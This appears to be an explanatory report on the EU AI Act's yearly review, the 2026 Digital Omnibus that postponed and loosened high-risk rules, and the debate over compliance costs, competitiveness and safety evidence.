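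The Commission first sorted the incidents by the rules that might apply to them. Almost half fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as data protection and copyright. About 10% concerned AI in regulated products, mainly medical devices and self-driving cars. Others involved unlabelled deepfakes or risks that had not yet harmed anyone. The Commission examined the remaining 30% or so more closely. About two thirds of these concerned practices that the Act bans or might need to ban, and the other third fell within the high-risk areas.

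The one potential gap the Commission found was AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Act already banned systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities, but the Commission concluded that those bans did not cover these tools, because they do not manipulate their victims into harmful behaviour.

Parliament and the Council had already reached a provisional agreement on the Omnibus, including the new ban, on 7 May. The review confirmed that decision 13 days later, so it gives little evidence that yearly reviews will find gaps before public pressure exposes them.

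The Commission set aside several other concerns to monitor. One member state had suggested banning AI designed to develop or spread malicious software, but the Commission thought existing cybersecurity and criminal laws seemed sufficient. Another asked whether therapy chatbots should be classified as high-risk. The Commission acknowledged that most of them fit none of the listed uses and said it would gather more evidence on them and AI companions. It also found many incidents of political disinformation that the high-risk list does not clearly cover.

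Most member states that gave a view saw no need to change either list, largely because they had no practical experience of the rules yet. This is a reasonable ground for waiting, but the Omnibus then postponed the high-risk rules, which also delays the experience the Commission wants. In the consultation, slightly more than 10% of respondents asked for new bans and about 20% asked for changes to the high-risk list. These figures are weaker evidence of satisfaction than they look, because the Commission counted everyone who skipped these questions as content with the lists.

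The yearly review is also limited to banned and high-risk uses, and does not cover the duties of companies that make the most capable models. Article 112 does not require a yearly check on whether the rules for biological weapons or loss of control still work.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Parliament adopted its first amendments on 26 March 2026. Talks with the Council failed in April because the two sides disagreed about products already covered by EU safety laws (SCL, *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They reached agreement in May. Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*,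 2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law came into force on 27 July.

The Omnibus took just over eight months, but legislators faced an unusual deadline. Without a new law, companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026, before the standards were ready. The Omnibus came into force six days before that date. An amendment that imposed new costs on companies might face more opposition and have no such deadline.

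The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for products by 12. For the listed uses, the Commission had proposed that the rules start six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027. Legislators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for. But if the standards are late again, companies could again argue for a delay.

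Other changes loosened the rules permanently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrows the definition of a safety component, which determines whether AI in a product is high-risk. Software that only shortens the wait for a lift would not count, but software that stops the doors from closing on someone would. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. The Omnibus also lowers the maximum fines for "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for most breaches falls from €15 million to €3 million.

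The Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must write corresponding ones into the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. If it does this properly, workers will be as well protected as before. For other products, the Commission can use delegated acts to switch off particular requirements where a safety law already gives equivalent protection.

The Omnibus also tightened the law. Besides adding the new ban, it introduced penalties for companies that withhold the help Article 25 requires them to give providers of high-risk systems. It also widened the legal basis for using sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, which previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. This should help companies detect discrimination, though with some loss of privacy.

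Supervision increased most at the AI Office, which gained exclusive responsibility for most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions. For these systems, it can carry out inspections on site or remotely, make a company's promises binding, and impose fines and periodic penalties. It must publish its decisions, and when a national authority asks it to act against a system, it has four months to say whether it will. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers. The recitals call for adequate staff and money but do not give a figure.

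Most of the loosening concerned particular uses and products. The Omnibus left the computing threshold and the exclusion for testing before release unchanged, so it did little for the companies that make the most capable models or for people worried about those models.

### Whether ChatGPT showed that the law can adapt

The chapter on general-purpose models is the largest change legislators have made in response to new technology. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, sees it as a success. He is defending provisions he helped to shape, and he works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

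He argues that legislators had noticed the problem well before ChatGPT. In an August 2021 consultation, his institute and others warned that the Commission's proposal did not address general-purpose AI. Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested in November 2021 that such AI might need separate treatment, and France developed the idea in 2022. By the end of that year, member states had agreed on some duties for providers of general-purpose systems. ChatGPT made the issue politically impossible to ignore, and Parliament added stricter rules for the underlying models in June 2023.

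Uuk also argues that legislators deliberately left the details to the Code of Practice, which the AI Office can update without reopening the law. He accepts that critics have reason to doubt whether the law can rely so heavily on a voluntary code. He adds that the result depends on enforcement, which had not begun when he wrote.

The same history supports a less favourable view, that the law follows events. Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators in 2023. They still consider the Act a shift from reactive to proactive regulation, because it requires companies to look for risks before harm occurs. But they leave open whether it will last as the technology changes.

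The dates suggest that noticing the problem took less time than regulating it. The duties on general-purpose models applied from August 2025, three years and nine months after Slovenia's suggestion, and the Commission could enforce them only a year later. Legislators were also lucky that the bill was still under negotiation when ChatGPT appeared. If it had already become law, the Commission would have had to propose an amendment and restart the legislative process.

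AI agents are a second test of Uuk's argument, this time with the Act already in force. Legislators negotiated the Omnibus while companies were putting agents into use, and the final text lists "Agentic AI" in a new annex. The annex only sorts AI systems into types so that testing bodies can state which ones they are qualified to assess. It adds no duties for providers of agents. The Code and future guidelines may do more, but so far the law has adapted less to agents than it did to chatbots.

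### The case from cost and competitiveness

Industry groups argue that the rules impose costs without making people much safer. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned the study in which the legal scholar Martin Ebers criticised the evidence behind the high-risk list. CCIA Europe's *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024) warns of overregulation and unjustified compliance costs but doesn't estimate them. Ebers' analysis is legal, so it can show that a rule is poorly justified but not how much it costs a company.

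Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, argued in his 2024 report on European competitiveness that complex EU rules hold back technology companies. His argument concerns EU regulation as a whole, not just the AI Act.

Some governments also wanted relief. In comments that the Council of the European Union collected in early 2026, Ireland asked for fixed postponements to give everyone legal certainty. It also asked the Council to consider a German suggestion to give member states more time to name their supervisors. These requests show that governments found the timetable hard to meet, but not that the rules harm European companies.

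The most detailed evidence comes from people who have to apply the rules. Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, report on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society. Most were broadly positive about the Act. The companies' main complaint was that it overlaps with other EU laws. N26, an online bank, estimated that the Act's conformity assessment overlapped by about 90% with German banking rules it already followed. Medical software makers feared they would face two sets of checks that might contradict each other.

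Some companies said they avoided high-risk AI even when this lost them business. Others reported slower development and hesitant investors. Small companies felt the burden most, since a start-up may need a compliance officer from its first day. Interviewees said customers were turning to large providers, assuming that such providers were more likely to comply. If that is common, heavy rules could increase large providers' market power, one of the hazards the Rathenau Instituut wanted governments to reduce.

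The civil society groups disagreed. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, a German digital rights group, objected that people were blaming the Act for stifling innovation before anyone knew how it would work. He asked what kind of innovation they meant and whom it would serve. Other groups feared that "simplification" was a pretext for removing protections.

The interviews explain why companies object, but they cannot show how common the problems are, because the sample is small and the researchers chose participants to cover a range of views. The high-risk rules had not yet taken effect, so much of the evidence concerns what companies expected or did in preparation. The evidence also does not separate the effects of the AI Act from other reasons European companies may lag behind, such as access to capital.

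Some compliance costs come from rules that are too weak. Hacker, Kilian and Costas point out that Article 25(2) does not oblige the maker of a general-purpose model to help a small company that builds a high-risk system on it. The small company must prove that its product is safe without knowing enough about the underlying model. A stricter duty on the model's maker would make compliance cheaper for its customers.

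### What lighter or stricter rules would do for safety

Nobody has measured how much safety the EU would lose with lighter rules or gain with stricter ones.

The claim that lighter rules would do little harm is most convincing where two laws require the same thing. If a bank already tests its credit software under banking rules, a second set of documents will not protect its customers much. But the requirements that do not overlap may be the most important. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a healthcare software company, told researchers that the only "really new" element in the Act was human oversight. If legislators exempted such companies entirely, people would lose that protection unless another law replaced it.

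Postponing the rules, by contrast, delays every requirement, including those that no other law contains. Of the 3,791 incidents in the Commission's review, about 10% concerned AI in regulated products and about another 10% fell within the high-risk areas. Together that is around 750 incidents in 17 months. Many happened outside Europe, some involved uses that the high-risk list does not clearly cover, and nobody knows how many the rules would have prevented. Still, harms of the kind these rules address are already happening, so the delay may allow some that the rules would have prevented.

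There is also little evidence that stricter rules would make people much safer. Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, so a stricter Act would do little about many of them. Most experts in the 2024 survey of safety measures thought outside audits would reduce systemic risk, but the survey did not measure whether they do. The ban on AI-generated sexual images is too recent for results, but it could provide better evidence. Researchers can compare how easily people find and use tools for making such images before and after December 2026.

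Stricter rules can backfire if nobody enforces them. Maria Zerhusen, head of research at the company Empion, said in an interview that companies which take the Act seriously spend heavily on compliance while others "simply ignore it because there are no enforcement authorities yet". Adding duties before anyone enforces the Act would raise costs for the companies that comply without changing what the others do.

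Past incidents are a poor guide to the risks of biological weapons and loss of control, because a single event could do more harm than all the others combined. The absence of such an event so far does not show that existing rules are sufficient. Legislators considering stricter rules for these risks face the "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues described. Limiting such rules to the few companies with the most capable models would at least spare the small businesses that complained in the interviews.

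Future reviews may not settle the dispute either. The EU AI Act requires the Commission to pay specific attention to authorities' resources, fines, technical standards and the number of companies entering the market in its reports due in August 2028 and every four years after that. The Commission must also take account of effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments, but Article 112 does not require it to estimate how much harm the rules have prevented.
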